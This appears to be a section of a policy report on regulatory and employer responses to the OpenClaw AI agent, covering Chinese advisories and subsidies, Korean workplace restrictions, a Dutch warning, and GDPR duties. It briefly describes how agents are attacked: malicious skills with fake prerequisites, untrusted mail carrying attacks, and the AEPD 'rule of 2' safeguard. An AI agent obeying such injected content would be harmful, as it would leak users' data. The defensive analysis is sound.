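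The public documents are firmer evidence. On 10 March, the national computer emergency response team called OpenClaw's default security settings "extremely fragile", according to Jiang (2026), in *China warns of security risks in popular AI agent OpenClaw*. A day later, a vulnerability database under the industry ministry published "six dos and six don'ts", which Caixin's *Tech Brief (March 12)* (2026) summarises in English. The Chinese text, in Huanqiu's *工信部:使用“龙虾”“六要六不要”!* (2026), covers offices, software development, personal assistants and financial trading. For offices, it prohibits unapproved OpenClaw agents on internal networks, but the document as a whole consists of suggestions. Binding rules therefore had to come from notices like those Bloomberg described, in which the state acted as an employer.

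Some of the advice was practical, such as avoiding any skill that asks users to download a ZIP file, run a shell script or enter a password. Anyone who followed this advice would have avoided most of ClawHavoc's fake prerequisites. Another rule was not to read untrusted documents, but a mail agent cannot follow that rule if strangers can write to it.

*Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks* (Cui, 2026) reports that the emergency response team and an industry association published longer guidelines on 22 March. They advised individuals to run OpenClaw on a separate device, or in a virtual machine or container, and to keep sensitive personal data out of it. Taken literally, the advice on personal data rules out connecting the agent to one's own mailbox.

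The guidelines also called on cloud companies to assess the service's security and strengthen their servers' basic protection. This could help more people than advice to users. Jiang reports that the major Chinese cloud platforms all offered OpenClaw with one click, and most of the exposed control panels that SecurityScorecard found were on rented servers. A few cloud companies could require a login on every new installation, which would also protect customers who don't read the guidelines.

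### Subsidies in the same week

On 7 March, four days before Bloomberg's report, Shenzhen's Longgang district published a draft plan to support OpenClaw. The Longgang government's *Longgang helps global AI developers launch at 'zero cost'* (2026) lists free installation help, up to 2 million yuan ($290,800) for companies that contribute key code to leading AI projects, and three months of free computing for people who start a business alone. Fortune (2026) reported grants of up to 10 million yuan, but the district describes that sum as an equity investment in promising projects.

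A development zone in Wuxi followed with 12 draft measures on 9 March. One-person companies could get up to three years of free office space, according to the Wuxi government (2026). The Standard's *China's Shenzhen backs OpenClaw AI with subsidies despite Beijing's security concerns* reports that a research centre under Shenzhen's health commission had just held an OpenClaw training session for thousands of people.

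Another Shenzhen district, Futian, began using a modified version of OpenClaw in its own offices that weekend. According to China Daily's *AI assists smart governance in Futian* (2026), the tool checks seven types of documents when someone applies to change a health permit and gives officials an opinion within minutes. It also sorts public complaints. The chief scientist of the company that built it said it ran on the government's external network, behind existing cloud security.

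The warnings and the subsidies are partly compatible. Futian's system had official approval and a company responsible for it, and an employee's private download would have neither. Beijing could reasonably want Chinese companies to build on OpenClaw while keeping unapproved copies out of banks. The plans for one-person companies are harder to reconcile with the warnings. Longgang proposed to help solo founders install OpenClaw, but they have no security department to approve it or check its settings.

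### Kakao, Naver and Danggeun

South Korean employers had restricted OpenClaw a month earlier. By 9 February, the internet companies Kakao, Naver and Danggeun had told their staff about the restrictions, according to Seo (2026), in *AI Freely Controls Computers*. Kakao told staff that it was restricting OpenClaw on its internal network and work devices to protect company information. The Asia Business Daily compared the breadth of the restrictions with those on the Chinese AI service DeepSeek in 2025.

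Kakao did not extend this caution to its customers. DigitalToday reports that the company's PlayMCP platform, where developers register MCP servers, supports OpenClaw. To connect an agent, the user consents to sharing data and pastes in text containing a one-time token that expires after ten minutes. The short expiry limits the damage if someone steals the token, but it doesn't make the user's own installation safer.

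Naver has given Claude Code to thousands of its engineers, according to Anthropic, which sells it, so Naver had no general objection to agents that can run commands either. One plausible reason it treated OpenClaw differently is that Naver can sign a contract with Anthropic, whereas in February nobody could sign one on OpenClaw's behalf.

### The Dutch warning

On 12 February, the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), warned of major security risks in agents such as OpenClaw. In a written reply to Zwinkels, a member of parliament, State Secretary Aerdts repeated the AP's advice to keep such experimental agents off systems with confidential or privacy-sensitive data, and called for great restraint for now (Zwinkels and Aerdts, 2026, *Vragen van het lid Zwinkels (CDA) aan de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken*). Dutch public bodies must assess the impact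 of an AI system before using it. A 2025 survey of these bodies found no sign that they often used autonomous assistants.

Zwinkels had sent the questions on 6 February, and the answers came on 29 April. At OpenClaw's average pace, the project would have shipped nearly forty releases in between. The AP's recommendation didn't depend on the version, so it was less likely to go out of date than advice about particular flaws.

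Singapore's authorities gave more guidance on how to use the software. IMDA, the country's media and technology regulator, applied its rules for agents to OpenClaw in its *Case Study* (2026). Two weeks later, CSA acknowledged in its *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026) that agents make people more productive, but warned of serious risks.

The AP's warning did not make OpenClaw illegal, but the AP enforces the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. A business that ignored the warning would find it harder to argue that it had taken suitable care.

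### What a business owes its customers

The GDPR applies to people and organisations that process personal data, meaning information about identifiable people. A controller decides why and how to process the data, and a processor does so on the controller's behalf. A freelance translator who lets the invented mail agent answer clients is the controller, even if the translator works alone and whatever the agent costs.

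Under Article 24, the controller must take appropriate measures to comply and be able to show that they work. Article 32 requires security that suits the risk. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), a guide from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), treats an agent as a means of processing data, so the business that chose the agent remains responsible. The business must reassess the risks when it introduces an agent.

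The AEPD suggests a minimum safeguard called the "rule of 2", under which an agent should have at most two of three properties: it receives material that may contain an attack, it can reach sensitive information, and it can act without a person's approval. The rule resembles Willison's "trifecta", but its third property covers any automatic action, including sending data out. The AEPD's example is an agent that answers email automatically. The translator can't stop strangers from writing and probably keeps confidential texts in the mailbox, so the remaining option is to approve each reply before the agent sends it.

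In *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023), on data stolen from Bulgaria's tax authority, the Court of Justice held that a successful attack doesn't by itself prove that security was inadequate, but the controller has to prove that it was adequate. A translator who gave an agent full access and left every safeguard off would struggle to prove this. Clients could claim compensation, including for distress over leaked letters. The Product Liability Directive does not cover distress alone. The translator would usually also have to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of learning of the breach. Fines for inadequate security can reach €10 million or 2 percent of a business's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

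The GDPR doesn't apply to an individual's "purely personal or household activity", so a family that lets the agent read its mail has no security duty under it. Someone whose letters are stolen from that mailbox has no GDPR claim against the family. But in *Lindqvist* (2003), the EU Court of Justice refused to apply the exemption to a woman who had described fellow church volunteers on a public website, and a person whose agent posts other people's details online could lose the exemption too. The company that supplies the family's model is still subject to the GDPR for its own processing.

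### No vendor to sign a contract with

When a business buys an online mail service, the seller is usually its processor. Article 28 of the GDPR allows the business to use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees, and requires a contract. The processor must keep the data secure, follow the business's instructions and report breaches to the business.

The developer of a self-hosted agent normally receives none of the mail it handles, so the developer is not a processor under the GDPR. The regulation's recitals only encourage software producers to take data protection into account. The translator can lawfully use the agent without a contract with the developer, but nobody has promised to test it or warn its users of an attack. The translator has to read the advisories, install the updates and decide whether the code is safe enough. If that is too difficult, the lawful choice is to keep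 the agent away from clients' mail.

Other parties may well receive the mail:

| How the translator runs the agent | Who else handles clients' mail | Contract under Article 28 |
|---|---|---|
| On a laptop, with a model on the same laptop | Nobody | None for the agent |
| On a laptop, with a rented model | The model company | With the model company |
| As above, with a remote MCP server that reads the mail | Also whoever runs the server | With both |
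| Through a firm that hosts the agent | The hosting firm and its suppliers | With the hosting firm, which needs contracts with its suppliers |

Private subscriptions to a model often lack such a contract. OpenClaw 2.0's installer offers to use AI accounts it finds on the computer, so an employee could easily send customers' mail through a private account.

The GDPR can apply to a hobbyist who runs a remote MCP server. Someone who runs one for businesses and handles their customers' data is a processor and has a security duty of their own, even if the service is free. Probably few individuals could offer the guarantees that Article 28 requires, so a careful business could not use their servers for customers' mail.

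An agent can also send data to new recipients during a task, for instance by signing up to a web service. The AEPD tells controllers to record where data goes and to set in advance which services an agent may reach. It doesn't want agents to give consent without some control.

### Finding the software, and whether bans reduced use

An employer can enforce a workplace ban only if it can find the software. Bloomberg's sources said some organisations had to report their own installations. UCAS, a Chinese university, similarly asks users in its notice *关于OpenClaw等开源AI智能体网络安全风险排查* to run a command on their own machines to check whether port 18789, which OpenClaw uses for connections by default, is open to the network.

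An employer could scan its whole network for that port, but the scan would miss copies that accept connections only from their own machine, which include many of the more carefully configured installations. A program that lists the software on company laptops would find those, but not a copy on an employee's home computer that receives forwarded work mail. The AEPD uses the term "Build Your Own Agentic" for the wider problem of staff setting up agents outside the organisation's policies because it is so easy.

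Employees may have OpenClaw without knowing it. Eight days after the Korean restrictions became public, the unauthorised release of Cline installed OpenClaw on programmers' computers without their permission. A rule against installing it does not help in such a case unless someone checks the machines.

Worldwide interest kept growing after the warnings. Digital Watch's *OpenClaw faces rising security pushback in South Korea* says that use continued to rise, but gives no figures. By 19 April, OpenClaw was claiming more than three million users, according to Khaleej Times' *AI 'agent' fever comes with lurking security threats* (2026). Its GitHub stars rose from the 260,000 that Longgang's government mentioned in March to about 388,000 in August. These totals are weak evidence of the bans' effect, because the bans could have removed OpenClaw from every Chinese bank without visibly slowing its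 growth elsewhere. It would be more useful to compare the number of installations inside the same organisations before and after a ban. Employers could do this if they inventory their laptops, but not if they rely on staff to report their own use, because a ban gives staff a reason not to report it.

Restrictions on users can still influence a developer. OpenClaw's team did most of its security hardening with companies in mind. The developer of a mail agent with 3,000 users will feel little of that pressure, since no ministry or employer is likely to have heard of the agent. A ban that names only OpenClaw doesn't cover it either. Employers could instead let staff run only approved programs, which would block both agents, but they would then have to review every harmless tool that someone wants to use. Freelance translators and families at home would still have to judge the agent for themselves.
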